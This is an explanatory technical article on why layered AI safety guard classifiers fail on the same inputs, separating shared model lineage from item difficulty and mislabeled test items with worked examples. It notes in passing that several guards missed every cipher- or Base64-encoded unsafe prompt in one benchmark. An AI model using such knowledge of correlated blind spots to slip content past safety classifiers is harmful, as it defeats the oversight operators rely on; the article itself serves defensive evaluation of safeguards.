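# Separating shared lineage from item difficulty and label noise in classifier error correlation

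## Why safety classifiers fail on the same inputs

Error correlation is the tendency of two classifiers to make mistakes on the same inputs. Engineers often run several classifiers side by side so that one can catch what another misses, but this works less well the more their errors coincide. The problem is an old one in machine learning and in the engineering of redundant systems, and it has come up again with guard models, the classifiers that label an AI system's prompts or responses as safe or unsafe.

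A guard model is separate from the system it protects. If it labels a user's prompt unsafe, the operator's software can refuse the prompt before it reaches the main model; if it labels a response unsafe, the software can withhold it. Operators rarely rely on a single safeguard. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) notes that security writers recommend stacking several because their mistakes are probably uncorrelated, but that this literature had not measured whether they are. Some correlation is expected because many guard models share some of their origins. Guards also fail together on difficult inputs, and they appear to fail together when the test's labels are wrong.

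### How developers make a guard model

Most developers start with a general-purpose language model, called a base model, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples labeled safe or unsafe. Meta built Llama Guard, released in December 2023, this way (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, *Llama Guard*, 2023). The researchers took opening prompts from a dataset on harmlessness by the AI company Anthropic and had an internal Llama model write responses, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team, staff who probe AI systems for weaknesses, then labeled the prompts and responses. Meta fine-tuned Llama2-7b on three quarters of the resulting 13,997 prompts and responses. The first word of Llama Guard's output is "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that word serves as a score.

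Human labeling is slow, so developers often have another model, called a teacher, do part of it. In *Reasoning Shield*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) labeled 7,000 training examples for the guard model ReasoningShield by majority vote among three large language models. People decided only the cases with no majority.

A guard's lineage consists of its base model, training data and teacher, and published lineages overlap a good deal. In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) built Nvidia's Aegis-Guard by fine-tuning Llama Guard on 11,000 human-annotated samples, whose prompts, like Llama Guard's, came from Anthropic's harmlessness data. They made two versions with the same lineage, except that the Defensive version learned to treat an ambiguous category, "Needs Caution", as unsafe and the Permissive version learned to treat it as safe. In *THINKGUARD*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025)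 built ThinkGuard by training Llama Guard 3 on a public set of human safety labels, to which larger models had added written explanations.

WildGuard's training data overlap with this family's, although Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, built it on Mistral-7b-v0.3, a base model from a different company. Some of the prompts in its 86,759 training items come from Anthropic's collections, including subsets that also went into the Aegis training data. The team used labels from OpenAI's GPT-4 to filter many of the responses, and took the harm labels for real users' prompts from OpenAI's moderation service. Models with different architectures can also share training data. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes a family of small encoder models, which classify text without generating any, trained partly on Russian translations of the WildGuard data and of a later Aegis dataset.

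Guard models from different vendors can share a base model, so the vendor's name is a poor guide to lineage. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the base model and training data of 18 guard models. Nvidia's NemotronGuard and Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 both start from Llama-3.1. PolyGuard, from Carnegie Mellon University and the research institute Ai2, shares the Qwen-2.5 base with Alibaba's Octopus. For 13 of the 18, the training data are wholly or partly in-house, so an outsider often cannot rule out that two guards are related, even if their base models differ.

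### The failure table and φ

Every method starts from a table with one row for each item and one column for each classifier. An item is one test example and its recorded label. A cell holds a 1 if the classifier's output differs from that label, which counts as a failure, and a 0 if they match. A joint failure is a row in which two classifiers both have a 1.

Take two columns, with failure rates p₁ and p₂. If the failures were independent, the two classifiers would fail together on a share p₁p₂ of the items. The correlation between the two columns of ones and zeros, written φ (phi), measures the departure from that figure. It is the difference between the observed share of joint failures and p₁p₂, divided by the product of the two columns' standard deviations. For a column of ones and zeros the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), so rearranging gives

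P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + φ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂)).

This identity holds for any two columns of the table and requires no assumption about why the failures coincide. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the usual argument for stacking is the special case φ = 0.

Suppose two guards each miss 10% of unsafe prompts. If their misses are uncorrelated (φ = 0), both guards miss 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%, of unsafe prompts. If φ = 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, where 0.09 is √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.90).

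| Share of unsafe prompts | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both guards miss | 1% | 5.5% |
| Only the first misses | 9% | 4.5% |
| Only the second misses | 9% | 4.5% |
| Neither misses | 81% | 85.5% |

At φ = 0.5, the second guard still cuts the miss rate from 10% to 5.5%. But an operator who multiplied the two guards' miss rates would expect 1%, less than a fifth of the actual rate.

Values of this size do occur. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested chat models prompted to judge whether an AI agent's proposed actions were dangerous. Two of them each missed 10.5% of the actions that should have been blocked. If their errors were independent, both would have missed 1.1% of these actions. They both missed 5.2%, which by the identity above gives a φ of about 0.43. The same arithmetic applies to fine-tuned guards that label conversations, but the number does not carry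 over directly because these were prompted general-purpose models and the labels were for actions.

φ can reach 1 only if the two guards have equal failure rates. If one guard misses 5% of the items and the other misses 20%, φ is at most 0.46, which it reaches when the worse guard misses every item that the better one misses. Two pairs of guards with different failure rates can therefore have different values of φ even if the failures in each pair overlap as much as possible.

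### Three causes, three remedies

A positive φ can come from hard items, wrong labels or shared lineage. All three appear in the failure table as a row with two ones, but they call for different decisions from someone who already runs one guard and is considering buying another.

Hard items raise φ even between classifiers with nothing in common. For example, the TRACE benchmark of Wu and colleagues contains requests that an attacker has encoded with a cipher or in Base64, a way of writing data as plain characters. Llama Guard 1, WildGuard and Octopus, whose base models come from three different families, all had an F1 score of zero on these prompts, which means that none of them correctly flagged a single unsafe one. A buyer who owned one of these classifiers and added another, expecting a different base model to make different errors, would have caught no more of these unsafe prompts.

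Yet the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 scored 55 out of 100 on the same prompts. Difficulty therefore depends on the set of classifiers, so the difficulty function θ(x) is defined as the probability that a classifier drawn at random from a stated population fails on item x. If the items are hard for every guard on the market, adding a guard of different origin helps little, and the buyer would do better to spend the money on human review or on decoding prompts before classifying them.

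Wrong labels can make two guards appear to fail together when both are right. If a test set labels a harmless prompt as unsafe, two guards that correctly output "safe" are both marked wrong. Accurate guards are especially likely to agree on such items, so label noise can make a pair of good guards look more dependent than a pair of poor ones. Such noise is plausible in safety data, since the annotators of the Aegis data agreed with each other only about 74% of the time, and audits of test labels find outright errors as well as disputes. A buyer who trusts the recorded misses will look for a guard that "catches" them and end up preferring one that blocks harmless prompts. The remedy is to correct the labels before comparing any guards.

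Shared lineage is the one cause that a buyer can address, by choosing a different guard. Two guards with the same base model may both miss a slang term that was rare in that model's training text. Guards that share training data also share its gaps, such as a kind of harm with no examples, and guards trained on the same teacher's labels inherit the teacher's mistakes. There is no particular reason for a guard with a different base, different data and a different teacher to fail on the same prompts, so joint misses should fall toward the level that difficulty alone would produce. They should still stay above p₁p₂, because some items will remain hard for both guards.

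In practice the causes act together, and φ combines their effects into one number. Yang tried to estimate how much of the judges' joint failure came from difficulty, but the estimate varied widely with how difficulty was measured. Where there were reliable records of which model had produced each verdict, using a judge from another vendor did not noticeably help. That result would be expected if hard cases were responsible, or if models from different vendors had been trained on similar data, and φ alone cannot be used to tell which explanation is right.

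### The lineage effect

The lineage effect is how much more often related pairs of classifiers fail together than unrelated pairs with the same failure rates on the same items.

Suppose two guards with a common base model each miss 10% of a set of unsafe prompts and jointly miss 5.5%. Unrelated pairs with the same individual miss rates jointly miss 4% of the same prompts, so the lineage effect is 1.5 percentage points. If errors were independent, a pair would jointly miss 1%, which gives the related pair an excess of 4.5 points. But 3 of those points also appear in unrelated pairs, so lineage cannot have produced them. A buyer who replaced one of the related guards with an unrelated one of equal quality could hope to reduce joint misses from 5.5% to 4%, but not to 1%.

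The definition needs both conditions. Without equal failure rates, a related pair of weak guards would fail together more often than an unrelated pair of strong ones merely because weak guards fail more often. If the pairs faced different items, one pair might get harder or worse-labeled items. When the items are the same, wrong labels and general difficulty affect both kinds of pair, so the subtraction removes most of their contribution.

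Subtracting the error correlation among unrelated guards from that among related guards removes most of the effect of item difficulty, but not all of it, because the method assumes that the items are about equally hard for both groups. Small guards may struggle with long prompts that large ones handle easily. If the related guards happen to be the small ones, the comparison will wrongly attribute their shared errors on those prompts to lineage. Undisclosed shared training data can bias the estimate in the other direction. If supposedly unrelated guards learned from the same data, their errors will also be correlated because of lineage, making the baseline too high and the estimate too low. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how the analyst codes ancestry, and that coding is bound to contain errors because so much training data is in-house.

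### Misses and false alarms

A guard model can label an unsafe item safe, which is a miss, or a safe item unsafe, which is a false alarm. If an operator runs a stack of guards and blocks whatever any of them flags, an unsafe prompt gets through only when every guard misses it, but a single false alarm is enough to block a harmless one. Correlated misses therefore make the stack less safe, while correlated false alarms mean it blocks fewer harmless prompts, since the guards tend to flag the same ones.

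Mixing misses and false alarms also distorts φ. Suppose half of a test set is safe and half is unsafe, and two lenient guards each miss 20% of the unsafe items, independently of one another, and never raise a false alarm. Each guard fails on 10% of the whole set, so if failures were independent across the set, both would fail on 1% of items. They both fail on 2%, because all the failures are in the unsafe half, and φ is 0.11 even though the guards' misses are independent. If one of them is replaced by a strict guard that never misses but raises false alarms on 20% of the safe items, the two guards never fail on the same item and φ drops to −0.11.

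Real guards differ in strictness. On TRACE, Google's ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 made far more false alarms than misses, while WildGuard, NemotronGuard and Llama Guard 4 leaned toward misses. If related guards tend to be strict or lenient together, pooling false alarms and misses would make a shared threshold look like a shared blind spot. Analysts should therefore split the failure table by recorded label and compute φ separately in each part.

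### A test set with a known composition

With real data, nobody knows for certain what caused each joint failure, so an invented example with known causes is useful. Its test set has 1,000 prompts, all labeled unsafe, so every failure is recorded as a miss and none as a false alarm.

Of these prompts, 800 are easy because they are plainly harmful, and guards seldom miss them. Another 150 are hard, for example because the request is hidden in a story or a code, and guards of every origin miss them much more often. The last 50 are harmless but mislabeled as harmful, so the failure table counts a correct output of "safe" as a failure.

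The analyst's table has 1,000 rows, all with the same label, and doesn't show which of the three groups each row belongs to. The analyst has to work out the groups from the pattern of failures or by rereading the prompts.

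## How much joint failure item difficulty produces on its own

Before attributing joint failures to lineage, an analyst must know how many the hard items would have caused anyway. Reliability engineers worked out the theory in the 1980s for redundant software. They had proposed that several teams write the same critical program separately and that the finished versions vote on each output, hoping the versions would fail independently.

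### Why separate development does not give independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs written by separate teams can't be expected to fail independently, even if the teams never communicate. Their model randomly draws a program from those that developers might write to the same specification, and randomly draws an input from those that arise in use. The model also applies to guard models if "guard" replaces "program" and "item" replaces "input".

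The difficulty function θ(x) is then the share of the population that fails on item x. A guard drawn at random from this population fails on x with probability θ(x). If we draw two guards independently, both fail on x with probability θ(x)².

To get the rates for a whole test set, average over its items. A single guard fails at the average rate, E[θ]. A pair fails jointly at the rate E[θ²], the average of the squares. For any quantity, the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

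P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

E[θ]² is the joint failure rate that independence would give, and Var(θ) is the amount that variation in difficulty adds. Unless every item is equally hard, this variance is positive, so guards drawn independently from one population have positively correlated failures on average.

Eckhardt and Lee compared joint failure to tossing two similar coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If someone picks the condition at random and then tosses both coins, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, which is more than the 0.25 expected from independent tosses. Neither coin affects the other, and their results are correlated only because both are tossed under the same condition.

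Guards are independent in the same limited sense. If an analyst already knows how hard an item is, one guard's failure on it gives no further information about whether the other will fail. Without that knowledge, the first failure is evidence that the item is hard, which raises the chance that the second guard also fails. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) shows that after one program fails, the other's chance of failing on the same input rises from E[θ] to E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ]. In the paper's small invented example, no program fails on the input that makes up 99% of use, and the remaining inputs vary in difficulty. A randomly drawn program fails 0.58% of the time. Two programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time if they were independent, but they do so 0.37% of the time. Once one program has failed, the probability that the other fails on the same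 input is about 0.64.

Programs with low failure rates can still fail together more often than independence implies, because the departure from independence depends on how much difficulty varies across inputs, not on its average level. Eckhardt and Lee considered a population of programs that fail on average on 2 in 10,000 inputs, with no input causing more than 10% of the programs to fail. Under the independence formula, a majority vote among five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but reaching that rate takes seventeen versions when the variation in difficulty is included.

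### When the two development methods differ

The formula above assumes that both guards come from the same population. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller dropped that assumption. As Littlewood and colleagues explain, a project can require its teams to use different programming languages or testing regimes, and each such method then has its own difficulty function. Write θA(x) for the chance that a program developed by method A fails on x, and θB(x) for method B. Given the item, both programs fail with probability θA(x)θB(x). Averaging over items gives

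P(both fail) = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is positive if the items that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. If the two methods are the same, it becomes Var(θ) again. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, and then the pair fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent. Suppose guards of type A fail on 20% of fraud prompts and never on violence prompts, guards of type B do the reverse, and the test set contains equal numbers of both kinds of prompt. Each guard fails on 10% of the items, and the two never fail together. Salako (2012), in *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software*, notes that the general model allows this extreme case, in which both methods produce faulty programs but the pair never fails.

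Real guards probably do not complement each other so neatly. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) applies the covariance formula to language models that write code and models that check it, and points out that the covariance cannot be negative if a common source of difficulty raises both functions. The article reports no data, but its reasoning applies to guards. A request in cipher is harder to recognize than the same request in plain English, whoever built the guard. The covariance could be negative only if differences in what the guards learned outweighed all the difficulties they share.

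### From methods to lineages

Neither model mentions lineage. The step that follows is a derivation made here from their assumptions, not a published result.

Suppose guards come from many lineages, and let θL(x) be the probability that a randomly drawn guard from lineage L fails on item x. The overall difficulty θ(x) is the average of θL(x) across lineages. An unrelated pair consists of one randomly drawn guard from each of two independently drawn lineages. Both guards fail on x with probability θ(x)², as in the Eckhardt–Lee model.

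To form a related pair, draw one lineage and then two guards from it. Given the lineage, both fail with probability θL(x)². The average of that over lineages is θ(x)² plus the variance of θL(x) across lineages, by the same algebra as before but with lineages in place of items. The term θ(x)² appears for both kinds of pair, so it cancels in the subtraction. Averaging over items leaves

P(both fail | related) − P(both fail | unrelated) = E_x[Var_L(θL(x))].

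Related pairs therefore fail together more often than unrelated ones to the extent that lineages differ in which items they fail on. (If there are only K lineages, all equally common, and an unrelated pair must come from two different ones, the gap is larger by a factor of K/(K − 1).) The gap is never negative, and an item adds nothing to it if all guards fail on it or none do. Lineages can differ most on items of medium difficulty, so a test set of plainly harmful prompts could miss a serious weakness that two related guards share.

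Lineages can differ in two ways, however, and only one of them is a shared blind spot. One lineage may simply be weaker than another across the board. To separate this from the rest, write

θL(x) = θ(x) + aL + dL(x),

where aL is the amount by which lineage L's overall failure rate exceeds the average, and dL(x) is whatever remains on item x. The remainder averages zero over the items for each lineage, so the cross terms vanish and the gap splits exactly:

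E_x[Var_L(θL(x))] = Var_L(aL) + E_x[Var_L(dL(x))].

If half the lineages fail on 5% of items and the other half on 15%, the first part is 0.0025, so related pairs would fail together on an extra 0.25% of items only because two weak guards fail together more often, on average, than a weak one and a strong one. The lineage effect excludes this part because it is defined by comparing pairs with the same failure rates.

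Some of the remainder can also come from overall strength. Suppose that, on a set of 800 easy and 150 hard prompts, guards from strong lineages fail on 1% of the easy prompts and 30% of the hard ones, while guards from weak lineages fail on 3% and 70%. If half the lineages are strong and half are weak, related pairs average 6.1 more joint failures than unrelated pairs. The formula assigns 1.5 of these to differences in overall failure rate and 4.6 to the item-specific remainder. Yet no lineage in this example has its own blind spot, because the same prompts are hard for all of them. The gap in failure rate between weak and strong lineages is just larger on hard prompts than on easy ones. A nonzero remainder alone therefore doesn't show that lineage matters. The analyst has to compare two weak guards from the same lineage with two equally weak guards from different lineages, or use a model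 that combines ability and difficulty more realistically, such as an item response model.

### The 950 correctly labeled prompts

This calculation uses the 800 easy and 150 hard prompts in the invented test set and excludes the 50 mislabeled ones, which also add joint failures. Every guard has a 2% chance of failing on each easy prompt, regardless of lineage. On a hard prompt, a guard drawn from the whole population has a 50% chance of failing.

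Each lineage has its own random half of the hard prompts on which its guards fail with probability 0.8. On the other half, they fail with probability 0.2. All lineages therefore have the same overall failure rate and differ only in which hard prompts they fail on most often.

A single guard misses on average 800 × 0.02 + 150 × 0.5 = 91 prompts, or 9.6%. If failures were independent, two guards would both miss an average of 91²/950 = 8.7 prompts. For an unrelated pair, the Eckhardt–Lee formula gives 800 × 0.02² + 150 × 0.5² = 37.8. For a related pair, the chance of a joint failure on a hard prompt is the average of 0.8² and 0.2², which is 0.34 instead of 0.25, so the expected total is 800 × 0.02² + 150 × 0.34 = 51.3.

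| Expected joint misses | On 800 easy prompts | On 150 hard prompts | Total | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If failures were independent | 7.3 | 1.4 | 8.7 | 0 |
| Unrelated pair | 0.3 | 37.5 | 37.8 | 0.35 |
| Related pair | 0.3 | 51.0 | 51.3 | 0.52 |

The related pair has 42.6 more joint misses than independence predicts. Difficulty accounts for 29.1 of them, about two thirds, and lineage for the other 13.5. An analyst who used independence as the only baseline would attribute all 42.6 to lineage and overstate its influence by a factor of three. A φ of 0.35 in this test set is not evidence of common origin.

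If the analyst could pick out the hard prompts and compute φ on those alone, the unrelated pair's φ would be zero, because each guard misses half of the hard prompts and the two miss a quarter of them together, as independence implies. The related pair's φ would still be 0.36. Every method that adjusts for difficulty does so because any correlation that remains among equally difficult items cannot come from differences in difficulty.

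On the same numbers, adding a second guard of the same lineage cuts the expected misses from 91 to 51, while adding one of a different lineage cuts them to 38. The difference widens with a third guard. Three guards of one lineage would all miss about 39 prompts, and three guards of different lineages would all miss about 19. If the guards' errors were independent, the expected number of prompts missed by all three would be less than one.

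### Evidence from software

John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of independence in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification, each meant to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. After each program had passed 200 admission tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Simultaneous failures were far more common than they would have been if the programs failed independently. According to Littlewood and colleagues, groups of three programs that voted were still about ten times as reliable on average as single programs, although some groups were less reliable than some individual programs.

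The experiment refuted independence but could not show whether the excess joint failures came from input difficulty or shared background. The students faced the same difficult inputs, but they had also taken similar courses, much as classifiers can share training data. Attributing the excess to difficulty would require measuring θ(x), and 27 programs are too few to do that well.

Public archives of programming contests hold enough programs to estimate the difficulty function directly. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) used 15,295 human-written solutions to one contest problem, which asks for the longest sequence that a simple arithmetic rule produces from any starting number between two given numbers. They ran every program on 5,000 inputs and recorded the share that failed on each input. Difficulty varied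 widely across inputs. About 43% of the programs failed on 3,725 of them, which is exactly the number of inputs in the test range whose first number is larger than the second, so many programmers probably assumed the two numbers would arrive in ascending order.

Almeida and colleagues also generated thousands of programs for the same problem with 14 language models. Programs written by commercial models failed only about 2.5% of the time on the inputs on which 43% of the human programs had failed. On another problem, which asks for the prime factors of factorials, human programs did fairly well, but more than 20% of the commercial models' programs failed on 98 of the 99 inputs, perhaps because they did not print the answer in the exact format the tests required. An item can therefore be hard for one population and easy for another, as in the Littlewood–Miller model.

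To measure the effect on redundancy, Almeida and colleagues discarded the worst programs until the average failure rate was one in 10,000. At that level, if failures were independent, a pair would be 10,000 times as reliable as a single program. For the sequence problem, pairs of human-written programs were 168 times as reliable, pairs of model-written programs about 3,300 times, and mixed pairs of one human-written and one model-written program about 6,300 times. In some pools the mixed pairs did better than independence predicts, which is the negative covariance that the theory allows. One mixed pool produced an improvement of 2.9 million times where independence predicts 100,000, but the most extreme figures deserve little weight because, as the researchers caution, a single remaining type of fault can dominate the result in such heavily filtered pools. The model-written pools also include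 both pairs from the same model and pairs from different models, so these figures do not isolate the effect of lineage.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with AI systems that write and test code. They used the original specification, the same 200-test admission rule and a million random inputs. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced an admissible program, and 27 of those programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

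Most of this excess came from one mistake. Two parts of the specification require the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Among the 21 programs with any failures, 121 of the 210 possible pairs had a φ of exactly 1, which is possible only if 16 of the programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The group included programs from different agents and in different languages. Where φ could be computed, it was 1 for 65% of the pairs from the same agent and 55% of the pairs from different agents. The mistake was evidently easy to make regardless of a program's origin, so difficulty explains most of the joint failures. However, models trained on the same faulty geometry code would produce the same pattern.

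Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, come closest to comparing related with unrelated pairs. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 contest problems in five languages. For each pair of solutions, they compared the number of shared test failures with the number expected if each solution's failures fell on the tests at random. On average across problems, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than this baseline. But the baseline is calculated as if all tests were equally hard, so by the Eckhardt–Lee argument most pairs should exceed it even if the models have nothing in common.

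The gap between pairs from the same model and pairs from different models is more informative, because both kinds of pair faced the same tests. Nogueira and colleagues report it in units of a score that equals φ times √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests. With ten ordinary tests per problem, their gap of 0.36 corresponds to a difference in φ of about 0.12. On edge cases, which probe the limits of a problem, the gap was 0.78 with about 21 tests per problem, or roughly 0.18 in φ. Shared origin seems to add something beyond difficulty, and more on the harder tests. But these figures are more likely to overstate than to understate what a common base model would contribute, because two solutions sampled from one model share their whole lineage, while two guards fine-tuned from one base model share only part of it. The score also adjusts for failure rates only under the assumption that all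 tests are equally hard.

The study's average score across all pairs rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases, mostly because there were more edge-case tests than ordinary ones. The researchers interpret the rise as stronger correlation under difficult conditions, but φ rose only from about 0.68 to about 0.77.

### How well the model fits a handful of guards

The Eckhardt–Lee result is an average over many random draws from a population, but a company choosing guards compares perhaps five existing products and wants to know about those five.

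An average over random draws may not describe any actual pair of programs. Eckhardt and Lee acknowledged that two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs even if they come from a population in which every input is equally hard, just as two heads in a row do not prove that a coin is biased. Pairs varied widely in the data of Ron and colleagues, where 16 of the 48 programs failed on the same inputs. θ(x) on those inputs is therefore at least one third, and on these failures alone the formula implies a φ of about one third for a randomly drawn pair. No actual pair matched this average, because two programs that both contained the mistake always failed together on those inputs and no other pair ever did.

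Chance also matters more than the number of test items suggests. In the running example, a related pair of guards is expected to miss 13.5 more prompts together than an unrelated pair. If each guard's failures on different prompts are independent, the number of joint misses for a single pair has a standard deviation of between 4 and 5, and the gap would usually be visible. But suppose the 150 hard prompts consist of ten kinds of disguise with 15 prompts each, and a guard catches either all or none of the prompts with a given disguise. The standard deviation then rises to more than 17, which is larger than the gap, so an analyst with one related and one unrelated pair could easily find that the unrelated guards fail together more often. Guards do sometimes miss every prompt of one kind, as when three of them caught none of the encoded unsafe prompts in the TRACE benchmark.

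The assumption that guards are independent draws is also doubtful. Salako questions it for software teams because they communicate at least indirectly, learned from the same reference books, and receive the same clarifications from a common management. Guard developers similarly read each other's papers, train on the same public datasets, and borrow each other's lists of harm categories. If such influences are present, the chance that two guards both fail on item x changes from θ(x)² to θ(x)² + C(x), where C(x) is the covariance that the influences create on that item.

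Salako's generalized models handle this by including the shared influences explicitly. Two developments that depend on the same event, such as a clarification sent to both teams, are not independent, but they can be independent given the event's outcome. The difficulty function then depends on that outcome as well as on the input. The lineage derivation above uses the same method, with lineage as the shared influence and its variance as C(x). The method works only for influences the analyst knows about. If two supposedly unrelated guards share undisclosed training data, that also adds to C(x), and the analyst will mistake that part for difficulty. The covariance can also be negative, for example if one company trains its guard on the prompts that a rival's guard misses.

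An item's difficulty depends on which population of guards the analyst has in mind. Suppose that eight of the ten guards on the market descend from one base model, the other two each have their own base, and only the eight fail on a certain prompt. Weighting every guard equally gives a θ(x) of 0.8, so the prompt looks hard for guards in general, while weighting every lineage equally gives one third, so it looks like a weakness of one family. Either weighting can be right, depending on the question. A regulator who wants to know how often the guards in use will fail should weight guards equally or, better, weight them by number of users. A buyer looking for a guard that fails on different prompts should weight lineages equally, because weighting guards equally would treat the dominant family's shared weaknesses as item difficulty.

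Without a population of guards to sample from, an analyst can draw pairs from the panel itself. If m of the panel's n guards fail on an item, a fraction m(m − 1)/(n(n − 1)) of the possible pairs fail together on it. Averaging this fraction over the items gives the joint failure rate of a randomly chosen pair, with no assumption about where the guards came from. The analyst can make the same count separately for related and unrelated pairs. The result describes those guards on those items and provides little evidence about new guards. With five guards, the share that fails on an item is also too coarse an estimate of θ(x) to use directly, so analysts use item response models.

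Salako's advice for software, applied to a buyer who cannot establish how differently two guards were developed, is to assume the Eckhardt–Lee model, in which both come from a single population. This gives no credit for differences that may not exist. The assumption is more cautious than the Littlewood–Miller model, but it is not cautious if the guards share a lineage. In the running example, the Eckhardt–Lee model predicts 37.8 joint misses, while a related pair has 51.3.

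## Finding mislabeled test items and correcting for them

A wrong label makes two guards that both answered correctly count as failing together. The number of these false joint failures depends on the share of wrong labels, the guards' accuracy, and whether the labeler is related to any of the guards.

### Random label errors

Suppose each label is wrong with probability η, regardless of how hard the item is or what the classifiers output. Let μ1 and μ2 be the error rates of two classifiers, measured against correct labels. With only two possible labels, a classifier's recorded result on a mislabeled item is the reverse of its true result. A joint failure is therefore recorded when either the label is right and both classifiers are wrong, or the label is wrong and both classifiers are right.

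Write J for the probability that both are truly wrong. The probability that both are right is then 1 − μ1 − μ2 + J, and the recorded joint failure rate is

(1 − η)J + η(1 − μ1 − μ2 + J) = J + η(1 − μ1 − μ2).

By the same reasoning, a classifier's recorded failure rate is μ + η(1 − 2μ). Subtracting the product of the two recorded failure rates from the recorded joint rate leaves

recorded covariance = true covariance + η(1 − η)(1 − 2μ1)(1 − 2μ2).

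The added term is positive if both classifiers are right more than half the time. It can turn negative on a set of very hard prompts if one classifier is usually wrong and the other is usually right.

If two classifiers are each 95% accurate and make independent errors, testing them on items with 5% wrong labels adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.038 to a true covariance of zero. Each classifier has a recorded failure rate of 9.5%, so φ is about 0.45. On 1,000 items, the two would average 47.5 joint failures, about 45 of them on mislabeled items that both classifiers got right.

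The table gives φ for two classifiers of equal accuracy whose true errors are independent.

| True accuracy of both | 1% wrong labels | 5% wrong labels | 10% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 95% | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 99% | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Wrong labels hardly affect φ for weak classifiers, but for strong ones even 1% of wrong labels can produce a φ that could be mistaken for evidence of shared lineage. So if developers keep improving their guards and analysts keep using the same benchmark, φ will tend to rise even if the guards' true errors stay independent.

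Real label errors may be more common in one direction than the other, which is another reason to split the failure table by recorded label. In the part recorded as unsafe, every mislabeled item is really harmless. If these items make up a share λ of that part, and guards 1 and 2 miss shares m1 and m2 of truly unsafe prompts and wrongly flag shares f1 and f2 of harmless ones, the wrong labels add λ(1 − λ)(1 − m1 − f1)(1 − m2 − f2) to the covariance. The rest of the covariance is the average of the covariances within the correctly labeled and mislabeled groups, weighted by the number of items in each.

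### Adding the 50 mislabeled prompts

The earlier calculation left out the 50 harmless prompts labeled unsafe in the invented test set. Assume that every guard wrongly flags 5% of harmless prompts, independently of the other guards. It correctly outputs "safe" on the other 95%, so its recorded failure rate on these prompts is 0.95. Any pair of guards, related or not, gains 50 × 0.95² = 45.1 joint failures.

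| | 950 correctly labeled prompts | All 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint failures, unrelated pair | 37.8 | 82.9 |
| Joint failures, related pair | 51.3 | 96.4 |
| Difference | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| φ, unrelated pair | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| φ, related pair | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Difference (from unrounded values) | 0.16 | 0.11 |

Each guard now has 138.5 recorded failures, and two guards that failed independently would share 19.2 of them. The related pair shares 77.3 more than that. Wrong labels account for 34.7 of the excess, item difficulty for 29.1 and shared lineage for 13.5. An analyst who used independence as the baseline would overstate the effect of lineage almost sixfold, compared with threefold when all the labels were right.

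The lineage effect stays at 13.5 joint failures because the wrong labels add the same number to both pairs. With random label errors, this holds for any two pairs with the same true error rates, since the added term η(1 − μ1 − μ2) depends only on those rates and the label error rate. The gap in φ shrinks from 0.16 to 0.11, although the guards have not changed, because the formula for φ divides by the standard deviations of the recorded failures, which the wrong labels increase. The ratio of joint failures also shrinks. The related pair has 36% more than the unrelated pair on the correctly labeled prompts, but only 16% more on the full set.

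Analysts should therefore state the lineage effect as a difference in joint failure rates between pairs with equal failure rates. φ is still useful for describing a single pair, but gaps in φ cannot be compared across test sets with different amounts of label noise.

The subtraction works only if the guards in both pairs are equally likely to be right on the mislabeled items. A guard that flags half of all harmless prompts would have 25 recorded failures on these 50 items instead of 47.5, so it would look better than it is. An analyst matching guards on recorded failure rates could then pair it with one that misses fewer unsafe prompts. The problem is worse when one of the lineages being compared also produced the labels.

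### When a model writes the test labels

Developers use models to label test data as well as training data. The labeling model's errors are related to lineage because classifiers trained on its labels tend to repeat them. In the failure table, a repeated error counts as a correct answer, and unrelated classifiers that get the same item right are recorded as failing together.

Suppose a model labeled the invented test set, producing the 50 wrong labels, and both guards in the related pair were trained on that model's output. Each guard independently repeats the labeling model's error on 80% of the 50 prompts. Both guards disagree with the wrong label on only 50 × 0.2² = 2 prompts, so their recorded joint failures total 53.3, while the unrelated pair still has 82.9. The lineage effect now appears to be −29.6 instead of 13.5. Both related guards wrongly flag 32 of the 50 harmless prompts, a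 serious shared fault that the table records as 32 joint successes. The related guards also have a lower recorded failure rate, 10.1% against 13.9%, but matching on these rates would not fix the comparison, because the wrong labels lowered it.

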